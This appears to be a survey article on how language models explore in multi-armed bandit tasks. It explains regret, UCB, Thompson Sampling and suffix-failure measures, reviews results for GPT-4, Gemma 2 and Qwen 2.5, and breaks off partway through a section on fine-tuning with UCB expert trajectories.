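# Early exploitation in language models trained on bandit tasks

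## Bandit tasks given to language models

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs, so it must use some of its choices to find out which option is best. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, on such tasks. The training reduced the 7B model's average losses to the level of the standard algorithms, but it also made that model more likely to drop the best option early in a run and never try it again.

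### The task and its regret

A K-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, has K arms, and pulling arm $i$ returns a random reward from a fixed distribution with mean $\mu_i$. The agent doesn't know these means. In each round it pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. For this reason, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) calls exploration necessary for finding the best arm. An episode is one run of pulls on one bandit, and the number of pulls in it, $T$, is the horizon.

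Most bandit work on language models uses Bernoulli or Gaussian rewards. A Bernoulli arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $\mu_i$ and 0 otherwise, like an advertisement that a visitor clicks or ignores. A Gaussian arm gives a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$, which can be negative. Chen and colleagues trained separate models on five-armed tasks of each kind. The means in the Bernoulli tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those in the Gaussian tasks came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise on each reward also had variance 1. Training episodes lasted 50 pulls and test episodes lasted 300.

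The difficulty of a bandit task depends largely on the gap between the mean rewards of the best arm and the next best. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a hard task with one arm at 0.6 and four at 0.4, and an easy one with one arm at 0.75 and three at 0.25.

Regret is the usual score. It adds up, over an episode, the expected reward that the agent lost by not pulling the best arm:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

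where $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$. Take three Bernoulli arms, A, B and C, with means 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. An agent tries each arm once. A happens to pay 0, B pays 1 and C pays 0, and the agent then stays with B for the remaining seven of its ten pulls.

| Arm | True mean | Loss per pull | Pulls | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
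| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 10 | 2.1 |

Regret is calculated from the arms' true means, which only the experimenter knows, and not from the rewards the agent collected, so it would still be 2.1 if B had returned a reward of 1 every time. The mistake looks small over ten pulls, but if the agent stays with B for 300 pulls, its regret is 60.1. An agent that pulled each arm ten times and then settled on A would finish with a regret of 7.

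An agent stuck on a worse arm loses the same amount every round, so its total regret grows linearly. In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) expect a good agent's regret per round to shrink towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

### Four standard algorithms

Greedy pulls every arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. The episode above follows this rule. A's average stays at 0 and B's stays above 0 after its first success, so Greedy never returns to A. In 18% of episodes with these three arms (0.3 × 0.6), the best arm, A, gives a reward of 0 on its first pull and at least one other arm gives a reward of 1. Greedy never pulls A again in any of these episodes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that starting with more pulls of each arm makes this less common but still possible.

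Epsilon-greedy follows the same rule except that with a small probability $\epsilon$ it pulls an arm at random. It will therefore return to A eventually, but its random pulls continue to reduce its average reward. On the hard task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers the expected reward by 0.016 per round (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) even after the agent has identified the best arm.

UCB, short for Upper Confidence Bound, directs its exploration at the arms it knows least about. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

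$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_t(a)$ its number of pulls, $t$ the number of pulls on all arms together, and $C$ a constant that sets the appetite for exploration. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the agent pulls the arm and creeps up while the agent pulls others, so UCB abandons no arm permanently. In the three-arm example with $C = 0.5$, it would go back to A or C after about eleven pulls, provided B's average had by then settled near 0.5.

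In some versions of UCB, an arm's exploration bonus grows while the arm goes unchosen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead use $\sqrt{1/N}$ as a practical shortcut, where $N$ is the number of times the arm has been chosen, so the bonus stays constant until the arm is chosen again. The "UCB" baselines in the two studies are therefore different algorithms.

Thompson Sampling explores at random, and explores more when the arms' means are more uncertain. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, called the posterior, which starts from a prior and narrows as rewards come in. On each turn it draws one mean per arm from these distributions and pulls the arm with the highest draw. With a prior that treats all means between 0 and 1 as equally likely, after the example's three opening pulls it would pull A next with probability 2/15, or about 13%, whereas Greedy's probability of doing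 so is zero.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the same guarantee for UCB and Thompson Sampling. Worst-case regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$, which is close to the best any algorithm can achieve. This guarantee describes how regret grows over long horizons and can mean little over a short one, as a single UCB choice shows. Chen and colleagues include a prompt that describes a five-armed bandit after 20 pulls. With their setting of $C = 0.5$ and the natural logarithm, the UCB calculation is as follows.

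| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.249 | 0.865 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.281 | 0.612 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.790 | 0.327 | 1.117 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.500 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.015 | 0.327 | 1.342 |

UCB pulls arm 4, which is also the greedy arm. Arm 0 gets by far the largest bonus but still ranks last, and it would win only if $C$ were above about 1.17. If arm 4 kept averaging 1.015, arm 0 could not overtake it before about round 600, which is twice the length of a test episode.

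That is a long time to ignore an arm based on one pull. If the prompt comes from the Gaussian training tasks, there is about a 10% chance that arm 0 is actually better than arm 4. So UCB at this setting, which is the teacher in some of the training described later, is already fairly greedy over these horizons.

### How a language model plays

A language model receives the bandit task as text. In the main scenario of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the model is in a room with five coloured buttons, each with an unknown probability of giving a reward of 1, and must collect as much reward as it can in a stated number of presses. Nie and colleagues give the same mathematical task to a model acting as a shopping assistant, which recommends products such as "Midnight Mirage Mittens" or "Opulent Oasis Overcoat" and is then told whether the recommendation earned a reward.

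The prompt also has to include the history of pulls and rewards, because the model has no other record of it. A raw history lists each past pull with its reward and grows by a line per round. A summarized history gives only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. For a plain bandit, the summary leaves out nothing important, because the arms' payoffs never change and so the order of the pulls doesn't matter. Nie and colleagues call such a summary sufficient, meaning that the best agent that reads it does as well per round in the long run as the best agent that reads the full list.

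Summarizing the history of past rounds helps, presumably because the model no longer has to keep track of the results itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Over 40 episodes of 200 rounds, the model ignored the best arm throughout the second half in 3% of episodes with a summarized history and in 12% with a raw one. Across all their experiments, which also covered GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, only GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and written reasoning explored satisfactorily. They saw this as partly bad news, because nobody can give the model such a convenient summary in tasks with many arms or changing circumstances.

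Chen and colleagues used the summarized history for all their training. They give the model the number of arms and a list of pulls and averages, then ask which arm to pull next, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another. The model generates the reasoning as text, and nothing outside the model checks it. In one reply from early in training, the model names UCB, writes out the correct formula with $C = 1$, adds up the pulls to get 21, computes a value for each of the five arms, compares them and answers "Arm 1". All five bonuses are too small (0.956, for instance, where the formula gives 1.234), though correct arithmetic would have led to the same arm.

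A program then extracts the arm from the answer, draws a reward, updates the counts and averages, and sends a new prompt. This prompt does not include the model's earlier reasoning, so if the model wrote in round 12 that arm 0 deserved another look later, it does not see that remark in round 13. The prompt also leaves out the horizon, so the model cannot tell from it whether 30 pulls remain or 280, although the value of exploring depends on how many remain.

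A language model must write a full reply for each pull. Chen and colleagues ran 64 test episodes of 300 pulls for each model on each type of task, which required 19,200 replies per combination. Because each episode requires so many replies, studies of language models use dozens of episodes, while studies of classical algorithms use thousands.

### Learning a policy for new bandits

The model's weights do not change during an episode, so it learns about the arms only from the prompt. It is trained beforehand on many bandits that a program samples at random. This training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes any history and returns a choice or a probability for each choice.

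A model trained on one fixed bandit could memorize that arm 3 has the highest average reward. Sampling new means for every episode prevents this, so the model can improve only by getting better at using the history of choices and rewards to choose the next arm. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and Chen and colleagues call the result a meta-bandit policy.

A policy trained on bandit tasks fits the kind of bandits it was trained on, including their accidental regularities. For this reason, Chen and colleagues kept one family of Bernoulli tasks out of training. In that family, all the inferior arms have the same mean, and a policy could do well by trying arms in turn until it found one that gave a reward more than half the time, a strategy that is useless on other tasks.

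The approach is older than language models. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights change slowly, only after a whole block of play on one task, while the internal state adapts quickly within the block. The objective counts the reward from the entire block, so the network has to find out early what the task is like, though nobody programs it to explore. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a similar network trained on several kinds of bandit, including some with related arms, to test whether it would learn to balance exploring and exploiting and use the relation between arms.

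*Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (Kveton, Mladenov and colleagues, 2020) frames the idea in terms of bandit theory. The method samples many bandits and adjusts the policy's parameters to lower its average regret across them. *Differentiable Bandit Exploration* (2020) takes the same approach and explains the tradeoff. Classical algorithms are conservative because their regret bounds hold for every individual bandit. A policy trained on the average can be less conservative, because doing badly on a rare bandit barely affects the average if it does well on many others. This tradeoff is the part of the older work most relevant to why trained agents give up on good arms.

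Unlike those networks, a language model has been pretrained on text about bandits before it is trained on a bandit task. Chen and colleagues' 7B model, for example, gave the correct UCB formula in its replies early in training. Training still has to change which rule the model applies and how reliably it applies it, and there are two main ways to do this.

### The two training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate. An expert algorithm, usually UCB, plays many bandits, and a program turns each of its decisions into a pair: the prompt at that moment and a model reply $s$ that ends in the expert's choice. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of that reply more probable given the prompt $o$ and the tokens before it, by minimizing

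$$-\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(s_j \mid o, s_{<j})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. Rewards play no part in this, and the model is never asked whether the expert chose well. If the replies contain worked calculations, as those of Chen and colleagues do, the model learns to reproduce the calculations too. All the histories come from the expert's play, however, so the model gets no practice with situations that only its own mistakes would produce.

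Reinforcement learning lets the model play and strengthens what worked. In the policy-gradient form used here, the model writes its own replies through whole episodes, each reply earns a reward, and the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $s_t$ the reply in round $t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went from that round on than the model's usual play would lead one to expect. A positive advantage makes the whole reply more probable, reasoning included, and a negative one makes it less so. Chen and colleagues use a common variant, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far a single update can move the model. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, likewise applied reinforcement learning to reasoning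 that the models had written themselves.

This method doesn't need an expert to supply the reasoning, but it can only reinforce behavior the model already produces occasionally. It also has to assign credit for a good episode among the model's 50 choices. This is hardest for exploratory pulls, which tend to lower reward in the current round and raise it, if at all, many rounds later.

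## Measuring whether an agent has stopped exploring

Regret measures how much reward an agent lost during an episode, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have kept losing. After 50 or 100 pulls, an agent that is still trying different arms can have the same regret as one that has settled on the wrong arm. Researchers therefore also count particular behaviors. Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced several of these counts because they could not run enough long episodes to tell good agents from bad ones by reward alone.

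### Suffix failures

An episode has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the agent never pulls the best arm from round $t$ to the end. Over $N$ episodes of $T$ rounds, the suffix failure frequency is

$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a^{(n)}_s \neq a^* \text{ for all } s = t, \dots, T\right]$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm and $a^{(n)}_s$ the arm pulled in round $s$ of episode $n$. Krishnamurthy and colleagues usually take $t = T/2$, so a 100-round episode fails if the best arm is missing from roughly the last 50 pulls. An agent that has stopped pulling an arm learns nothing more about it, so a longer episode would not correct the mistake.

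The Greedy algorithm shows how such failures arise. With two Bernoulli arms whose means are 0.6 and 0.4, Greedy starts by pulling each arm once, which gives one of four possible pairs of rewards.

| Better arm pays | Worse arm pays | Probability | What Greedy does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Stays with the better arm for good |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Stays with the worse arm for good |
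| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Tie, either arm can still win |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Tie, either arm can still win |

In the second row, which covers 16% of episodes, Greedy abandons the better arm for the reason given in the previous section. Ties make the true failure rate higher. If Greedy breaks ties at random, then after two zeros it keeps choosing at random until one arm returns a one, and the worse arm does so first in 40% of these episodes. This adds 9.6 percentage points, and episodes that start with two ones add more.

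More arms make the problem worse, because each inferior arm has its own chance of a lucky first pull. With one arm at 0.6 and four at 0.4, the best arm gives no reward on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others gives a reward with probability $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$. Greedy therefore fails in at least 35% of episodes. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds on this task, Greedy had a suffix failure in 48% of them, UCB in 2% and Thompson Sampling in 1%. On their easier task, the same calculation gives a failure rate of at least 14% for Greedy, and they measured 19%.

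An agent can have a low suffix failure frequency without learning anything. One that picks among five arms at random has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing the best arm 50 times in a row. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that has abandoned an arm from one that would have returned to it after the episode ended. As the example in the previous section showed, UCB with a small exploration constant can go hundreds of rounds without choosing an arm, and it would count as failing if that arm happened to be the best.

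The measure also does not reflect the size of the mistake. In the Gaussian tasks of Chen and colleagues, a program draws the means at random, so the best arm's mean is sometimes only slightly higher than the next. Dropping the best arm then barely lowers the expected reward but still counts as a full failure. The result also depends on $t$, since more episodes fail when the starting round is later. At $t = T$, the measure is the share of episodes whose last pull was not of the best arm. Two suffix failure rates are comparable only if the horizon and the starting round match.

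### Four companion measures

The ten-pull episode from the previous section can illustrate the other measures. The agent tried arms A, B and C once each, then stayed with B, although A was the best.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix failure at round 6 | A is missing from rounds 6 to 10 | Yes |
| Greedy frequency | 7 of the 7 pulls after the opening three | 100% |
| Best-arm frequency | 1 of 10 pulls | 10% |
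| Action coverage | 3 of 3 arms | 100% |
| K × MinFrac | 3 × 1/10 | 0.3 |

Greedy frequency is the share of pulls that go to the arm with the highest average reward so far. A high value early in an episode suggests that the agent has stopped exploring. A high value later is harder to interpret, because an agent that has correctly found the best arm should also pull it nearly every time. On Krishnamurthy and colleagues' easier task, UCB had a greedy frequency of 94%. Five of the nine GPT-4 prompts they tested on that task reached at least 97% with no suffix failures, though they ran only three episodes per prompt. A low value doesn't show that an agent is still exploring, because it can get stuck on an arm that doesn't have the highest average.

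Best-arm frequency, the share of pulls that go to the arm with the highest true mean, is the closest of these measures to regret. The two are interchangeable when all the inferior arms have the same mean. On the five-armed task above, for example, regret is 0.2 times the number of pulls of the other arms. But a best-arm frequency of 50%, averaged over episodes, could mean that the agent pulls the best arm half the time in every episode, or that it always pulls it in half of the episodes and never in the rest. More rounds won't fix the second case. A histogram over episodes tells the two apart, and Chen and colleagues use one to compare their models before and after training.

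Action coverage is the share of arms that the agent has pulled at least once by round $t$:

$$C_t = \frac{\left|\{a : N_t(a) > 0\}\right|}{K}$$

Coverage doesn't require the true means, so researchers could compute it for tasks where nobody knows the best arm. It identifies agents that never try some of the arms, which is the most basic failure to explore. But full coverage is weak evidence that an agent has explored enough, because Greedy reaches 100% after $K$ pulls and still fails in 48% of episodes on the five-armed task.

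K × MinFrac is designed for the opposite fault, an agent that spreads its pulls almost evenly and never narrows them down. MinFrac is the share of pulls that went to the least-pulled arm, averaged over episodes:

$$K \cdot \text{MinFrac}(t) = K \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_a \frac{N^{(n)}_t(a)}{t}$$

Multiplying the least-pulled arm's share of pulls by the number of arms gives a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every arm was pulled equally often. The value should fall as an episode goes on. It is 0.3 in the ten-pull episode only because the episode is short, and after 100 rounds of the same behavior it would be 0.03. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat it as a sign of failure if the value is still well above those for UCB and Thompson Sampling near the end of the horizon. A low value alone doesn't show whether an agent is good or stuck, because both kinds of agent neglect some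 arms. They therefore plot the value against suffix failures and call an agent successful only if it avoids both suffix failures and a high value.

### GPT-4 and the trouble with short-run reward

The 2024 experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues are now mostly of historical interest as a test of models, because all three models date from 2023 and one was a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But the experiments are still the clearest demonstration of why reward alone is a poor measure of exploration.

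Krishnamurthy and colleagues built their prompts from five two-way choices, which gives 32 designs:

- The scenario was either coloured buttons or advertisements.
- The instructions were neutral or hinted that the agent should balance exploring and exploiting.
- The history was raw or summarized.
- The model named one arm, or gave a probability for each arm and let a program draw from them.
- The model answered at once or reasoned in writing first.

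They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable reply, so any exploration can't be due to this randomness. GPT-4 often didn't reason when asked to, so for that model they added a variant that repeated the request at the end of the prompt.

The main runs had 100 rounds, with 20 episodes per configuration for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was much slower and more expensive, so it was run on only ten representative configurations, with 10 episodes of each. The table gives selected results on the five-armed task, with suffix failures measured from round 50. The basic prompt uses buttons, neutral instructions and a raw history, and asks for one arm without reasoning. Median reward is scaled so that 0 is the expected reward from always pulling an inferior arm and 1 is the expected reward from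 always pulling the best arm.

| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | Greedy frequency | K × MinFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Thompson Sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 46% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, basic, with summary | 0.60 | 60% | 99% | 0.07 |
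| GPT-4, basic, with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary, reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 93% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, the same with repeated request | 0.47 | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more reward than UCB, 0.63 to 0.55. Yet in half of its episodes, it never pulled the best arm after the midpoint, compared with 2% for UCB. The last row shows the one successful configuration mentioned in the previous section. Four of the failing GPT-4 prompts earned a higher median reward than it did.

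Part of the explanation is luck. The reward scale from 0 to 1 spans a difference of only 0.2 per pull, or 20 over 100 rounds, so the basic prompt's lead over UCB is 1.6 rewards per episode. Chance alone moves an episode's total by about 5 in either direction, so ten episodes are too few to establish a lead that small.

The other reason is that 100 rounds are too few for exploration to make up for the reward it gives up early on. By round 100, UCB had typically collected about 9 fewer rewards than the best arm would give on average, mostly because it was still testing inferior arms. An agent that happens to commit to the best arm early avoids this loss and does better than UCB, while one that commits to an inferior arm does worse but loses at most 20 rewards in expectation over 100 rounds. Mixing the two kinds of episode gives a respectable result, especially when measured by the median, which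 doesn't reflect how bad the worst episodes were.

Over a longer horizon, stuck episodes keep accumulating regret while UCB's regret grows more slowly. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran the standard algorithms for 500 rounds with the same gap of 0.2 between the best arm and the others. Greedy's average regret was 48.5 and UCB's was 17.6. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt for 20 episodes of 500 rounds, the suffix failure rate rose above 60% and GPT-4's reward fell well behind that of the standard algorithms. Even 200 rounds may be too few to rank agents correctly by reward. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 200-round simulations, Greedy had a median reward of 0.60 and Thompson Sampling 0.59, although Greedy had suffix failures in 47% of episodes and Thompson Sampling in almost none.

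The table also shows why no single measure of behavior is sufficient. GPT-4 fails about equally often with the basic prompt and with the basic prompt plus a summary, but its greedy frequency is 52% without the summary and 99% with it. With the summary, it plays almost exactly like Greedy. With the raw history, it tends to stay on one arm for long stretches, often an arm that doesn't have the highest average. Its K × MinFrac with the raw history is 0.03, lower than Greedy's 0.05, which corresponds to a single pull of the least-used arm. GPT-4 therefore never tried some arm in at least three of the ten episodes. When GPT-4 was asked for probabilities, suffix failures disappeared, but it kept spreading its pulls, so K × MinFrac rose to 0.41 and median reward dropped to 0.33.

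The evidence for the successful prompt is also limited. Even if the true failure rate were 10%, ten episodes would pass without a failure about a third of the time. The longer runs described in the previous section, with a failure rate of 3%, are stronger evidence. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report results for this prompt only on the five-armed task with buttons. The same combination of hint, summary and reasoning did not help the other models. GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of episodes and Llama 2 in all ten, both worse than Greedy. An agent that picked one of the five arms at random and never left it would fail in 80% of episodes.

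Later work suggests that more than one prompt can succeed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and colleagues got both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the same five-armed task over 100 rounds. Their prompt asked for reasoning and probabilities, and it gave the history with each loss weighted by how unlikely the model had been to choose that arm. Without the weighting, GPT-4o had suffix failures again and GPT-4 spread its pulls too evenly. In both studies, success depended on giving the model a history that had already been processed.

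Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried a test of single decisions, which takes less compute. They showed GPT-3.5 50 histories of 30 rounds each and recorded whether it picked the arm with the highest average or the arm with the fewest pulls. The results depended heavily on which algorithm had produced the histories. UCB, for example, picked the least-pulled arm 46% of the time on random histories and only 9% of the time on histories from its own play. Two GPT-3.5 prompts that failed over full episodes looked normal on this test. An agent's early choices determine what it sees later, so a test of exploration has to run for whole episodes.

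### What Gemma 2 does before fine-tuning

Schmied and colleagues examined smaller open models in more detail before training any of them. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played 64 Gaussian bandits for 50 rounds, choosing among arms presented as coloured buttons and seeing the raw history of their play.

With ten arms and written reasoning, the 2B model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. UCB would have tried all ten arms in its first ten pulls. The models tried almost no new arms after about the first ten rounds. To check that the horizon wasn't too short, Schmied and colleagues ran the 2B and 27B models for 100 rounds, and the share of arms tried stayed flat.

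If the models chose which arms to try without regard to payoffs, coverage of 65% would mean they never pulled the best arm in 35% of episodes. The real share is probably lower, because a model that finds the best arm early tends to stop exploring, which reduces coverage without doing any harm.

With 20 arms, the largest models tried 45% of them. This is harder to call a failure, because trying all 20 would take 40% of the episode. Low coverage is a fault only if enough rounds remain to benefit from a better arm. The 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short horizon.

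Coverage also depends on how the task is worded. When the arms had numbers instead of colours, Gemma 2 27B covered almost 90% of ten arms and 60% of twenty. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed the same early plateau as Gemma 2. With 20 arms, the best Llama 3 model covered 65% and the best Qwen 2.5 model 35%. Larger models didn't always cover more arms. With ten arms, Qwen 2.5 7B covered about ten percentage points more than the 14B version. When the 3B version answered without reasoning, it always tried five of the ten arms and then committed to one. Chen and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B sizes, but on five-armed tasks with a summarized history, so these coverage figures don't carry over directly.

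Schmied and colleagues also found that the small and large Gemma 2 models stop exploring for different reasons. They took short random histories, repeated the last pull up to 100 times, and measured the probability the model gave each arm. The 2B model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even though another arm had a better record, and its choice became more certain as the repetitions increased. They call this frequency bias. The 27B model picked the most frequent arm only 14% of the time and mostly picked the greedy arm instead.

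An agent with frequency bias gets stuck repeating an arm that isn't the greedy one, so greedy frequency alone would not reveal the problem. Frequency bias might explain why GPT-4, with the basic prompt, had many suffix failures but a greedy frequency of only 52%, although Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test for it.

In a third experiment, Schmied and colleagues tested whether the 27B model fails because it doesn't know what to do. They told it to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the value of each arm and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if it calculated the highest value for the arm whose true UCB value was highest. The reasoning was correct about nine times out of ten, but the model usually pulled a different arm. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

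The exact size of the gap is unclear from the text. Schmied and colleagues' April 2025 preprint and the ICLR 2026 version both give two figures for greedy actions after correct reasoning, 58% and 64%. The breakdown of results in the ICLR version suggests how the discrepancy arose.

| | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

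The six cells add up to 100%, so 58.1% is the share of all actions that were greedy and followed a correct calculation. The rows with correct reasoning add up to 90.3%, so the share of correct calculations that the model followed with a greedy action is the higher figure, 64% (58.1 divided by 90.3). The model acted on only 24% of its correct calculations. The paper also reports the share of correct reasoning inconsistently, as 87% in the main text and 89% in the appendix.

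Schmied and colleagues use "greedy" in a special sense, for the arm with the highest UCB value among those already tried. The "optimal" arm is the one with the highest UCB value overall. Once the model has tried every arm, these are the same arm, and choosing it counts as optimal. The two can differ only while some arm is untried, because UCB gives an untried arm an infinite value. So every greedy action in the table means that the model passed over an arm it had never pulled.

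This makes the finding narrower than it first appears, because in those rounds the model only had to recognize that untried arms come first, not balance averages against bonuses correctly. In the sample reply that Schmied and colleagues print, the model has pressed two buttons a total of 11 times. It gets one of the two averages wrong (0.92 instead of 0.79), assigns the untried buttons an infinite value and describes them as a high priority. It then presses the button with the better average again, on the grounds that its value is high enough to justify another try. Stronger instructions, including a direct statement that infinite values always win, made little difference.

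### Tests of newer models

More recent tests confirm that small models not trained on bandits still stop exploring early. Gurjar and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B for 500 rounds, with 20 episodes per setting. At temperature 0, it had suffix failures in 90% of episodes, compared with 46.5% for Greedy and 1.1% for UCB. Its best-arm frequency was 10%. These two figures for Llama imply that it pulled the best arm almost always in two episodes and almost never in the other 18, so it probably chose an arm at the start and kept pulling it.

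Raising the temperature to 1 hardly changed this, and failures still occurred in 85% of episodes. At 1.5 the failures disappeared and best-arm frequency rose to 67.5%, but regret was still 34.6, about twice UCB's. Gurjar and colleagues explain that random word choices often leave the chosen arm unchanged, and that enough randomness to change it also makes the model less able to stay with a good arm and more likely to give invalid answers.

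*TextBandit* (2025) compared four small models that had to answer without written reasoning. Qwen3-4B picked the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 25.4% for Phi-2. The paper describes models that chose an option at random and then kept exploiting it although it wasn't the best. Qwen3-8B's poor result may be partly due to the format, since the model kept trying to reason when the task called for a short answer. Its average best-arm frequency also can't show whether it was mediocre in every episode or stuck on a worse arm in most of them.

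Prompting also matters. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 had the lowest regret on three- and five-armed bandits when the prompt explicitly told it to explore. Without that instruction, models often committed early to an inferior arm.

There is less evidence about models that reason at length before answering. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested OLMo, Qwen3 and Google's Gemini, all with reasoning enabled. It dropped the 8B models because they explored too little, and kept Qwen3-32B over the 14B version, which performed about the same. It limited the open models to 150 tokens of reasoning per choice, roughly a hundred words, but set no limit for Gemini. Any difference between Gemini and the open models could therefore be due to reasoning length as much as to the model itself. The failure rates of GPT-4 in 2024 and of 8B models since then don't reliably indicate how the largest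 current models explore.

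## Supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories

One remedy for a model that stops exploring too early is to train it on the decisions of an algorithm that explores for longer, usually UCB. This works well on familiar tasks, where even a 3-billion-parameter model can match UCB's average reward. But the model also copies the expert's limited exploration, and it can miscalculate when the rewards or the episode length differ from those in training.

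### The procedure

Chen and colleagues built their supervised models in five steps.

1. They chose UCB with $C = 0.5$ as the expert. UCB is deterministic, so each history has one correct answer, and it applies the same formula whatever distribution the rewards come from.
2. A program drew new arm means for every episode, and UCB played each bandit for 50 pulls.
3. From these episodes the program took 32,768 decisions, spread evenly over the 50 rounds. Each one paired the summarized history at that moment with the arm UCB pulled next.
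4. A template turned each decision into a written reply that calculates the UCB value of every arm, compares the values and names the highest. For the 20-pull prompt shown in the first section, the reply works through five sums and ends with arm 4.
5. The model learned to predict each token of these replies, using the loss given in the first section. It went through the data six times in batches of 256, which comes to 768 weight updates.

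Producing this data takes very little compute because no language model has to play an episode. In the same study's reinforcement learning runs, the model generated 3,200 replies for each of 500 training steps.

### What the expert shows the model

The model can only copy as much exploration as the expert does. On the Gaussian tasks, UCB pulled the greedy arm 83.3% of the time over the first 50 rounds. The Greedy algorithm did so 90.0% of the time, or in 45 pulls out of 50, so its five opening pulls evidently counted as non-greedy. UCB also starts by trying each arm, so it made only about three more non-greedy pulls per episode than Greedy. If the training data has the same mix, UCB returns to an arm that looks worse in roughly 2,200 of the 32,768 examples. In the rest, it tries an arm for the first time or pulls the greedy one.

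Chen and colleagues chose $C = 0.5$ because it performs well on both kinds of training task. Over 50 rounds on the Gaussian tasks, UCB at this setting earned an average of 0.91 per pull, the same as Greedy. Choosing the constant by short-run performance favours limited exploration, and the model then learns that level of exploration as correct.

The same constant also has different effects on different tasks, because UCB's bonus doesn't grow with the size of the rewards. One test setting multiplies both the spread of the means and the noise by $\sqrt{3}$. There, $C = 0.5$ is equivalent to about 0.29 on the original tasks, so UCB is greedier. Chen and colleagues found that their imitating models agreed with UCB more often in such settings, and they attribute this to UCB's greedier play. Frequent agreement with the expert is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to explore.

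Another choice is whether to train on the expert's actions alone or on worked calculations. With actions alone, the whole loss falls on the few tokens that name the arm, and the model has to choose an arm from the history without writing down any intermediate steps. Worked calculations put most of the loss on the intermediate numbers, after which the model only has to pick the largest. They also let researchers compare the model's numbers with the correct ones, which is how Chen and colleagues discovered the failures described below.

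### Results on familiar tasks

Nie and colleagues demonstrated this approach early, in 2024, using actions alone. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models in their study, separately on two datasets of 50 UCB episodes each. One dataset came from an easy Bernoulli task with five arms and 300 rounds, and the other from a hard one with 20 arms and 1,000 rounds. They then tested the models on 16 kinds of bandit, with 30 runs on each.

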